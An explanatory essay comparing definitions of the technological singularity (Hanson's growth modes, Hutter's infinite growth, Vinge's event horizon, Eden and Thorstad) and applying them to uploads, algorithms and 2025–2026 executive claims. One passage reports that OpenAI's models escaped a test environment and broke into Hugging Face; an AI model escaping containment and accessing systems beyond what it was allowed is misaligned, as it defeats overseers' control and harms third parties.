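Some definitions describe the singularity by its effects, such as a jump in economic growth, growth that becomes infinite, or a future that nobody can predict. They mention neither self-improvement nor a level of ability, and they cover any possible cause, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But they are hard to dispute unless they specify what grows, how fast and how far, and several don't.

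### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's definition is the most concrete of these because it uses a quantity that economists already measure. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by uneven and very rapid change. He thinks at least two have already happened, separating three *growth modes*, or long periods when the world economy doubled at roughly regular intervals.

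| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

The foraging figure comes from estimates that the population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in two million years, which is between eight and nine doublings. Each new mode took over in less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Farming took over in a few millennia and industry in a few centuries.

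If the next jump resembles the last two, the economy will grow 60 to 250 times as fast as it does now. Hanson concludes that it would double in a week to a month, but dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. His range fits better with the doubling time of 6.3 years that *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) estimates for industry once the slow transition from farming is complete, which gives 9 to 38 days.

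The forecast also depends on how the modes combine. When Hanson added them, he needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret, and his estimates of the next doubling time ranged from 18 days to four years. When he allowed modes to complement or replace one another, the extra mode disappeared and his estimates fell between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The two models fit the historical record almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, so the record gives little reason to trust the more precise forecast.

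Hanson's definition doesn't specify a mechanism or a level of intelligence. He expects brain emulations to cause the next jump, but he says the forecast doesn't depend on how fast machines become more intelligent. Machines that do most mental work as well as people would be enough. He rules out other causes because they affect too little of the economy. Even radical nanotechnology would only make capital for manufacturing cheaper, which accounts for less than 10 per cent of American output. If a tenth of all costs disappeared, the economy could produce about 11 per cent more, a one-time gain rather than a new growth rate. Wages, by contrast, make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

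Other people see continuous acceleration in the same history instead of separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the successive doublings of world output since the year 0. They took 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20, and the latest has taken more than 20. Up to about 1975, this looks roughly like a *hyperbola*,

x = C/(T − t),

where x is output, t is the date, and C and T are constants. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until T, when x becomes infinite. On this reading the Industrial Revolution was no separate event, only a stretch of the curve where the acceleration became noticeable.

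Growth since then has not fit the hyperbola well. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004, with an average error of 10 per cent, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term trend. Hanson's modes would predict the steady growth of recent decades. But the older data can provide little support for either theory. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had built an elaborate statistical model of this history conceded that the data were so bad that the mathematics might give no more insight than informal argument.

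### Infinite progress in finite time

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Kendiukhov's strong singularity applies the same idea to machine intelligence. Kendiukhov argues that this definition avoids disputes about where to set a threshold, because a quantity that becomes infinite passes every threshold.

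In Kendiukhov's illustration, machine intelligence A grows exponentially while humans do the engineering, and reaches the human level after ten years. Machines then take over the engineering, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA², where k is a constant. A becomes infinite about 26 months later. A tenfold error in the level of human intelligence changes this date by only about five years. The date depends much more on the equation. If A's percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of with A itself, growth keeps accelerating but A never becomes infinite.

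Hutter and Kendiukhov both accept that physics probably rules out a strict singularity. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argues that growth must eventually slow, regardless of what engineers discover. Computing requires particles, and nothing travels faster than light, so the number of particles within reach can grow at most with the cube of time. A civilization that had expanded at the speed of light for 1,000 years would need another 260 years to double the volume it occupied, and 327 more to double it again.

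These limits are very far off. Hutter thinks turning the whole planet into the most efficient computer physics allows would be a reasonable approximation to a singularity. Kendiukhov quotes two researchers who describe singularities as "mathematical idealizations" that don't exist in nature but signal an abrupt change, comparable to a phase transition such as water turning to ice.

An infinity in a growth formula may reveal little about what will happen. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Population stopped following the curve around 1970 and is now a little over eight billion. The infinity correctly implied that the trend would break by 2026, but it gave no indication that growth would slow.

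The strict definition doesn't really get rid of thresholds either. If A can never become infinite, a strong singularity can never happen, so people who want to use the idealization have to decide how large A must be to count as close enough to infinite.

### What insiders and outsiders would observe

Hutter also asks who would notice a singularity. He imagines a society of software minds, whom he calls *insiders*, and ordinary humans watching from outside. Suppose the insiders need two years of their own time to double the speed of their computers, and everything in their world, including the clocks, speeds up at the same rate. The outsiders would see speed become infinite after four years, as in Yudkowsky's half-serious argument, but the insiders would experience endless steady progress, with each doubling taking two years. If the insiders could see the outside world, they would see it slow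 down and finally stop.

So the same events can be a singularity when measured by one clock and ordinary exponential growth when measured by another. The insiders needn't become more intelligent. If they use the extra computing power to support a larger population, each individual's intelligence stays limited. The society might become more intelligent as a whole, but Hutter notes that involving more people in a decision doesn't reliably improve it. If only the minds speed up and their surroundings don't, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, until they run short of information.

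Outsiders wouldn't see intelligence become infinite. At first they could record events and replay them slowly, falling further behind, but eventually their equipment would be too slow to record them. The insiders would also have good reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Outsiders might still measure heat and other large-scale physical properties. They would be fairly safe if the computers improved while using a fixed amount of matter. If the computers were spreading, outsiders would have to compete with them for matter and would probably lose.

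Hutter's most damaging point for the strict definition is that whether intelligence becomes infinite can depend on the scale used to measure it. Perfect play sets an upper limit on how good anyone can be at chess. If perfect play scores 1 and a program's score I rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year, there is no explosion. But if we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I), a score of 0.99 becomes 100, a score of 0.9999 becomes 10,000, and perfect play becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* covers this in its theorem, which requires the gains in A to add up without limit as well as generation times that shrink fast enough. On the first scale the gains add up to 1, so they don't meet that condition.

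It is unclear whether general intelligence has an upper limit. Hutter helped devise a formal measure, between 0 and 1, of how well an agent achieves goals across all possible environments. A theoretical agent that no computer can run gets the top score. Hutter doubts humans are close to the top but can't rule it out. He also points out that a tiny advantage near the top might decide who controls everything, much as split seconds decide races.

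### A future nobody can predict

Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman minds to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary from beyond which no light can reach an outside observer. He expected existing models to break down when such minds arrived. This definition does not require choosing a scale.

Szabo objects that if unpredictability defines a singularity, the stock market is a rolling singularity, as are most aspects of the weather. He doesn't see what is new about an unpredictable future, since futurists are bad at predicting anyway. Few people in the 1440s envisioned a society in which most people could read, yet such a society arrived without a singularity.

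One reader replied that people can predict a good deal about both markets and the weather. Nobody knows whether shares will rise tomorrow, but investors have useful estimates of long-run returns and of how often prices crash. Climate scientists' forecasts of warming differ by only a few degrees. Neither example is therefore wholly unpredictable, which makes the definition harder to use, because the future after superintelligence might also be predictable in some respects and not in others. Finney's example of a butterfly that knows only to avoid large animals had already suggested this.

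Chess shows that prediction can even get easier as the other mind gets better. An amateur can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict the result. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points. A lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent, and a lead of 800 gives 99 per cent. As the gap widens, the moves become harder to foresee and the winner becomes easier. This works because everybody knows what a chess player is trying to do. People who didn't know what a superintelligence wanted could predict only that it would probably succeed, which might tell them very little about the world it would produce.

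Vinge could also answer Szabo that he names a particular cause of uncertainty and expects the uncertainty to be far greater than any before. In the discussion with Finney and colleagues, he compared the likely change to the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. This answer distinguishes the singularity from a bad day on the stock market, but it also makes the definition depend on the arrival of superhuman minds, so unpredictability adds little to a definition based on a capability threshold.

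The horizon's position also depends on the observer. In the same discussion Michael Lorrey argued, like Krieger and colleagues, that it would recede as people approached, because technology would help them imagine the future better. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" because he doubted that the person would survive the change in any ordinary sense. He pointed out that a child develops from a four-cell embryo, but that it would be odd to describe this as the embryo moving on to better things.

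The future can also become unpredictable without rapid growth. Damien Sullivan imagined humans dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities. No novelist could write stories about such a world, but its economic output might rise only modestly, so Hanson would not call it a singularity. He would use the term for an economy that doubled every month by copying familiar kinds of worker, even though people might understand that economy fairly well.

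### Combining the parts

Requiring several of these features at once should exclude the odd cases. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that every careful account of a singularity before mid-century has three features:

- *Acceleration* is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, economic output or computing power for a given price.
- *Discontinuity* is a turning point in human history, which Eden explains with the event horizon.
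- *Superintelligence* is a level of intelligence at which ordinary measures such as IQ become meaningless.

The stock market and the Industrial Revolution both fail this test. But the features are less strict than they appear. Eden allows the discontinuity to last anything from a few hours to several decades, and the list of quantities that might accelerate is long. The definition also excludes the views of some people Eden cites in support of it. Hanson's next growth mode doesn't require superintelligence, and Vinge didn't mention acceleration in the two claims to which he reduced his position in 1998.

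Separating the features does help show where people disagree. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, agrees with the singularity's supporters about acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. He sees no reason to think that, on a cosmic scale, this step is more important than earlier leaps in complexity.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, starts from a similar definition but replaces superintelligence with an unspecified quantity. A singularity hypothesis is then the claim that growth in a particular quantity will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI, which has to grow exponentially or hyperbolically until AI is far enough ahead of humans to control humanity's future. He takes the size of this lead from the hypothesis's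 supporters, who mention minds 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human, or as far above us as we are above mice.

| Definition | What grows | How fast | How far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's | World output | 60 to 250 times as fast as now | Not stated |
| Strong singularity | Machine intelligence | Infinite by a fixed date | No limit |
| Event horizon | Nothing specified | Not stated | Past the point where models work |
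| Eden's | Any of several quantities | Accelerating | To superintelligence |
| Thorstad's | General intelligence of self-improving AI | Exponential or hyperbolic, and sustained | Hundreds of times human level, or the gap between mice and people |

A fully specified definition is easier to criticize than one that refers only to rapid change, because people can calculate and compare what it implies. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. He thinks even this rate is often too slow for what people mean by an explosion. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

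### Thorstad's case against the growth

Thorstad doesn't dispute that machines might reach human-level intelligence, but he argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect the growth that a singularity would then require. He says that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical resources run short, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

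The first of these, that good ideas become harder to find, has the best data. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and chips kept improving only because the industry spent far more on research. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. The remaining fish are harder to catch even for better anglers, so he expects AI systems that do research to face the same problem.

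The chip figures are less discouraging than they seem. At one doubling every two years, 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold fall in research productivity means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Thorstad warns that even a small rate of decline becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement, but the research workforce compounds too. If every doubling of software quality also doubled the number of AI researchers a project could run, 21 doublings would multiply the workforce by about two million, against an eighteenfold rise in difficulty. Software ideas may get harder to find much faster than chip ideas do, as the estimates Chan and colleagues use suggest, but the outcome still depends on whether the workforce or the difficulty grows faster. A reader of Thorstad's blog made the same objection to a post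 in which he wrote that progress must slow if each doubling is harder than the last, but added that his paper avoids this mistake.

Thorstad's argument about computing power is also open to question. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times as intelligent as those in 1972, which he expects many readers to find implausible. Like the early sceptics, he adds that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess and Go, and he reports the same pattern in protein folding and weather prediction. Whether these gains look linear may depend on the scale used to measure them, as with chess ratings. He invites his opponents to name a better measure, which is fair because a hypothesis about the growth of intelligence needs some way to measure it.

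Thorstad is more persuasive when he replies to the arguments on the other side. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also concerns skill at design, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Bostrom suggested that the first brain emulation would be easy to improve. Thorstad accepts this, but sees no reason why a few quick improvements should continue all the way to superintelligence.

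An earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022), called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" leaves room for new evidence and is easier to defend, because weak arguments for a claim don't make it false.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* responds to criticism like Thorstad's by accepting that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could still change AI models' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds the evidence mixed, but considers it plausible that returns to software research are high enough for hyperbolic growth. It cites a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that gives even odds, with great uncertainty, of AI making economic growth roughly ten times as fast by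 the end of this century.

It also cites an estimate by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of a better than 50 per cent chance that AI will lead to at least a century of technological progress in a decade. This forecast specifies a quantity, a rate and an extent, but the extent is far smaller than in the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. It requires progress to average ten times its usual pace for ten years, but doesn't require any machine to be hundreds of times as intelligent as a person. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Whether a century of progress is close enough to current knowledge is a narrower question than whether there will be a singularity, and people can look for evidence about it.

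## Testing the definitions on uploads and algorithms

Anyone who claims that uploading or a better algorithm would bring on a singularity needs a definition that lets other people check the claim. Such a definition should pass four tests:

1. Two informed people classify the same case in the same way.
2. Somebody could observe something that would settle whether a singularity has happened.
3. The cause is separate from the effect, so people can ask whether one leads to the other.
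4. The definition doesn't assume the conclusion that people are arguing about.

A definition can assume the conclusion of one argument but not another. A threshold definition leaves open whether uploading would lead to a singularity, but not whether a superhuman AI would.

Definitions that combine several senses tend to mix causes with effects. DT Next's *AI hype* says the term has "a precise meaning", which it credits to Vinge. Machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, which triggers an acceleration too rapid for humans to predict or control. This combines a threshold, a mechanism and two effects. Under this definition, no singularity would have happened if AI passed human level but then improved itself slowly, and people would need other words to ask why the acceleration hadn't followed.

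### Five cases

The table below applies one version of each definition:

- Self-improvement: a system makes a better version of itself or a better successor, which then does the same.
- Threshold: a machine or an enhanced person outdoes every ordinary human at nearly all intellectual work.
- Growth: the world economy doubles in months, as Hanson expects.
- Unpredictability: people's models of the future stop working.

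"Open" means that two people could classify the case differently even if they knew everything about it. "Measure" means that people know what to measure, but the description of the case doesn't determine the result.

| Case | Self-improvement | Threshold | Growth | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One upload at normal speed | No | No | No | No |
| A million uploads at 1,000 times human speed that never alter themselves | Open | Open | Measure | Open |
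| An AI that improves its own training methods under human direction | Open | No | Measure | Open |
| A fixed AI better than every human | No | Yes | Measure | Open |
| A fast SAT solver in one person's hands | No | Open | Measure | Open |

**One upload running at normal speed** adds one worker to the world, who needs at least a thousand chips. It makes no visible difference to the economy and doesn't improve any mind. The upload thinks no better than the original person did, and people who knew that person could predict the upload's behaviour about as well as they could predict the person's. It would meet the threshold definition if the threshold were the level of a typical human, as it is in Chalmers's definition of AI.

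A million uploads running at a thousand times human speed would do a billion years of thinking in a year. Even at Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a brain as a spiking network, they would need about a trillion present-day chips.

The uploads never alter themselves, but they could design faster chips and move onto them. That would be a speed explosion, but it would count as self-improvement only if the "self" includes the hardware. Whether the uploads meet the threshold definition depends on whether speed counts as ability. In a one-hour exam, each upload would have almost six weeks of unbroken thinking time and could beat any human. If the humans also had six weeks, the best of them would do as well as the uploads.

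In 2010, during the LessWrong argument about diminishing returns, one participant considered a single upload with an IQ of 150 running a million times faster than a human, so that a year of thinking would take 32 seconds. The participant wrote that such an upload "might as well be a FOOM in terms of capability". They doubted that AI could keep improving itself indefinitely, but thought a sudden takeoff didn't require that. This judges the upload by its capabilities. Someone who defines the singularity by self-improvement could agree about those capabilities and still deny that the upload amounts to a singularity.

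Under the growth definition, whether uploading counts as a singularity depends on what the uploads do. If they only wrote philosophy for one another, world output would barely change, but if they took over most desk work, output might grow as fast as Hanson expects. Economists with the same output figures would agree on whether the definition was met.

Unpredictability is harder to judge because the definition doesn't specify how much prediction has to fail. The uploads have human motives, which makes them easier to predict than an alien mind. But a thousand years of their history would pass in one calendar year, and a person in 1026 could have predicted very little about 2026.

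*AI singularity explained*, by Shivam, gives a real example of an AI improving its own training methods under human direction. It describes an AI safety research problem that Anthropic gave to a team of Claude agents. The agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

Shivam thinks recursive self-improvement can in principle be checked, because a system either does it or doesn't. But people who agree on every detail of this experiment can still disagree about whether it counts, just as Amodei and Anthropic defined the term differently. A comment on the post *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement* suggests that the difference is whether a human has to intervene before each new round.

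DT Next answers no because a model's weights are fixed after training and because humans start every loop of training or engineering. The first reason is weak if successors count, since a model with fixed weights can still help to train the next model. The real dispute is over the second. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, an early attempt to explain the singularity to newcomers, pointed out that it had been decades since humans designed computers on their own. If the human share of the work shrinks gradually, any line between assisted and autonomous improvement is arbitrary.

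Better AI algorithms do not meet the threshold definition of a singularity, because an AI can be good at improving training methods and bad at most other work. Whether they meet the growth definition again depends on economic output, since faster AI research may take years to affect the economy. They may also make the future harder to predict, but it is unclear how much harder it would have to be to count as a singularity.

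Suppose an AI is better than every human but never changes and never designs a successor. By definition, it has crossed the threshold without self-improvement. Its effect on growth depends on what it costs to run. At $10,000 an hour, most employers would keep hiring people. Vinge would expect existing models of the future to fail, but people might still predict a good deal, as an amateur can predict that a grandmaster will win.

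**A fast SAT solver in one person's hands.** The solver is a tool, and using it doesn't improve it. Its owner might use it to build an AI that improves itself, but that would be a different case. It's unclear whether an owner with the solver meets the threshold definition, which also covers enhanced people. A person with a calculator isn't considered superhuman, but Vinge counted people as superhuman if their interfaces with computers were intimate enough.

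An owner who secretly broke codes could become very rich without adding anything to world output, so growth would have to be measured here too. Whether events become unpredictable depends on who is predicting, since the owner could read other people's messages and might predict events better than ever. People worried most in this case that one person might gain a dominant influence over society, which none of the four definitions covers.

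### What people could observe

The growth definition settles every case, but only once the economic figures are available. People can check sooner whether a threshold has been crossed, provided they have agreed on the test.

Self-improvement is harder to observe. According to Shivam, Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to release its next leading model and 73 to release the one after that. In 2026 the average gap was about 60 days. These gaps look like the shrinking generation times that a runaway process needs, but companies choose when to release a model and what to call it, and more frequent releases may each bring a smaller improvement.

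The definition based on unpredictability does worst. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports Bostrom's comparison of the singularity to falling into a black hole, where someone who crosses the event horizon notices nothing unusual. If the comparison holds, the people most affected can't tell whether a singularity has happened. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes Vinge's warning that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved. Surprise is less of a problem for a definition, because people can notice an event they didn't foresee, such as an earthquake.

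### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

The philosopher William James described a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, but whether he went round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He did if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

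Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. To test for this, he bars the word and asks both sides to state their disagreement without it. If they still disagree about some claim, and settling it would settle at least part of the original argument, the dispute is partly about facts. If they can't find such a claim, the dispute was probably about the word. When two people offer rival definitions, he replaces the word with numbered versions, such as "singularity₁" and "singularity₂", and asks whether they disagree about either.

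In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed. Jackson thought a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and neither had happened.

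Altman and Jackson seem to disagree only about the word "singularity". Altman didn't claim that the models had set their own goals, and OpenAI had been able to shut them down. According to Shivam, the AI researcher Stuart Russell went further and said Altman himself didn't believe the threshold had been met. Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

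Altman's disagreement with the scientist Gary Marcus is partly about facts. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Marcus writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that it most likely won't arrive this decade. Even without the word "singularity", they would disagree about when a machine will far surpass the best humans.

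People can also seem to agree only because they use the same word. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" that same month, but neither he nor Altman defined it, so nobody can tell whether they were making the same claim.

Calling a dispute verbal needs evidence too. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that in philosophy the accusation carries a heavy burden of proof, because it implies that careful people have been arguing about nothing. Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that no other vocabulary can express the disagreement, and suggests that "good" might be one. "Singularity" isn't, since people can talk about growth rates and test scores without it.

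### Uploading and the singularity without the word

The sentence "uploading would cause the singularity" contains at least four claims. With dates and levels added for illustration, they are:

- Speed: within ten years of the first cheap upload, the world economy will be doubling in less than a year.
- Level: within the same ten years, some mind will outdo every ordinary human at nearly all intellectual work, even when the humans get as much thinking time.
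- Mechanism: uploads will have created that mind, by improving themselves or by building an AI, and it would not have existed by then without them.
- Control: the group that owns the first uploads will be able to overrule every government.

Hanson roughly accepts the claim about speed but rejects the one about control, and his forecast doesn't need the claim about level. Shulman took the possibility of control much more seriously. They therefore disagreed about facts, such as how long a leading project could keep its advantage, and could argue about those facts without using the word "singularity".

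Vinge thought that the most conservative form of uploading would make a mind faster without raising its level of intelligence. Someone who expects superhuman AI to arrive before uploading would accept that a superhuman mind will exist but reject the claim about how it will arise.

Each claim needs different evidence. Economic statistics would settle the first, and tests with equal thinking time the second. The mechanism is harder to establish, because that would require estimating what AI researchers would have achieved without uploads. The obvious test of control is whether a government could still inspect the project or shut it down.

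Separating the claims also explains how people with identical expectations can seem to disagree widely. Suppose two people each give the claim about speed a 50 per cent chance and think that, if it comes true, the claim about control has a 20 per cent chance. If one uses "singularity" for the speed alone and the other requires both claims to be true, the first will put its probability at 50 per cent and the second at 10 per cent.

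### What replaced the word after 2013

MIRI's name change in 2013 was part of a wider move away from the word "singularity". AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, notes that alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend, now mostly use narrower terms.

Some of the proposed definitions fit inside one another. *Rapid capability gain* means that AI goes quickly from having little impact on the world to having an enormous one. A *hard takeoff* is a rapid capability gain that happens in a sudden jump. An *intelligence explosion* is a hard takeoff caused by recursive self-improvement.

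Other people use the same terms in ways that don't fit this scheme. AISafety.info reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff. That would be a contradiction if every intelligence explosion were a hard takeoff. He uses "slow" to mean that progress is continuous, and his slow takeoff still leads to hyperbolic growth.

"Takeoff" is also ambiguous. AISafety.info defines it as a transition to superintelligence, and on that definition even a hard takeoff doesn't require self-improvement. IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* says the term has a recognised meaning in AI circles, which is the point when AI begins to improve itself. A takeoff could therefore have already started in one sense and still be decades away in the other.

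"Rapid capability gain" doesn't specify a mechanism, but "rapid" still needs a definition. Yudkowsky would measure the time between an AI that can do moderately impressive things and one that could destroy the world. People could apply that definition only after the second kind of AI existed.

One person missed the word "singularity" because "intelligence explosion" sounds like a process, and he wanted a name for the outcome. An alignment researcher replied that he still used "singularity" for the event and "post-singularity" for the time after it.

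### The return of the word in 2025 and 2026

Altman opened his 2025 essay, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He drew on several senses of "singularity" without defining it. He called AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but said this was different from an AI updating its own code completely autonomously. He also expected faster research and robots that build other robots, which belong to the growth sense.

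Altman's essay fits the unpredictability sense badly. He found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but he also predicted systems with novel insights in 2026, said useful robots might arrive in 2027, and expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but Vinge's followers had used the term differently.

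Altman called progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponential growth does look like this. If something doubles every year, the next year will add as much as there is now, while the last year added only half as much. The curve looks this way from every point on it, so no point is an event horizon.

In *Welcome to the singularity*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) collected examples of several technology leaders using the word. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in an August letter that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe's new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year, and incorporations through one of its products had more than doubled. These are signs of a boom in new businesses, but they don't show that the whole economy is growing faster.

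Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that most of the singularity is still to come. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, but later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Huang's two statements are compatible if a singularity requires more than AGI.

In October Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank that "the singularity is here". Kahn reports that he meant AI speeding up science to a pace that humans will struggle to keep up with. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays a Reuters story on the same lecture, describes the singularity as AI development outpacing human control. These definitions differ, because people could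 struggle to keep up with science and still be able to turn the AI off.

Clark also presented a scenario in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* calls it extreme and "singularity-esque". Growth would average about 9.4 per cent a year over four years, a rate that doubles output in just under eight years. This would be extraordinary for a rich country, but far slower than the doubling every few months in Hanson's definition.

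Marcus complained that, so far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term, and he tried several definitions himself. He argued that humans can still turn AI off, haven't merged with it, and can still see some way into the future, and that no AI is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. This is a good way to test a vague claim, because if the claim fails under every definition, the choice of definition doesn't matter. However, he left out the sense in which the claim is strongest, that AI increasingly helps to build the next AI.

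### Keeping or dropping the word

The main reason to drop "singularity" is that people can use it to make claims that can't turn out to be wrong. Nobody could settle a bet on whether the world entered the singularity on 1 January 2026. A writer can define the word each time, but others often leave out the definition when they repeat the claim, as the two accounts of Clark's lecture show. Once someone has stated a growth rate or a level of ability, the word adds little except its associations with Kurzweil and science fiction.

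But replacing the word hasn't ended the confusion. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed that OpenAI published two pieces about recursive self-improvement (RSI) on the same day in September. He wrote of "RSI", "I think it's their new AGI". He explains the term as AI systems helping to train their successors, which is much looser than the autonomous process Anthropic described in June.

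"Singularity" is also widely known, which helps anyone trying to get finance officials to take a possible upheaval seriously. Chalmers observes that some words have practical power because of their associations, so how people apply them can matter even after philosophers have separated their different meanings. But the same associations also help a company seeking attention or investment.

A better reason to keep the word is that the changes it covers might happen together, as Vinge expected. Historians use "Industrial Revolution" for a combination of new machines, faster growth and social upheaval, without setting an exact threshold. But they named it after it had happened, when they could point to the events they meant. People who argue about a future singularity can't do that yet, so they depend much more on the definition.
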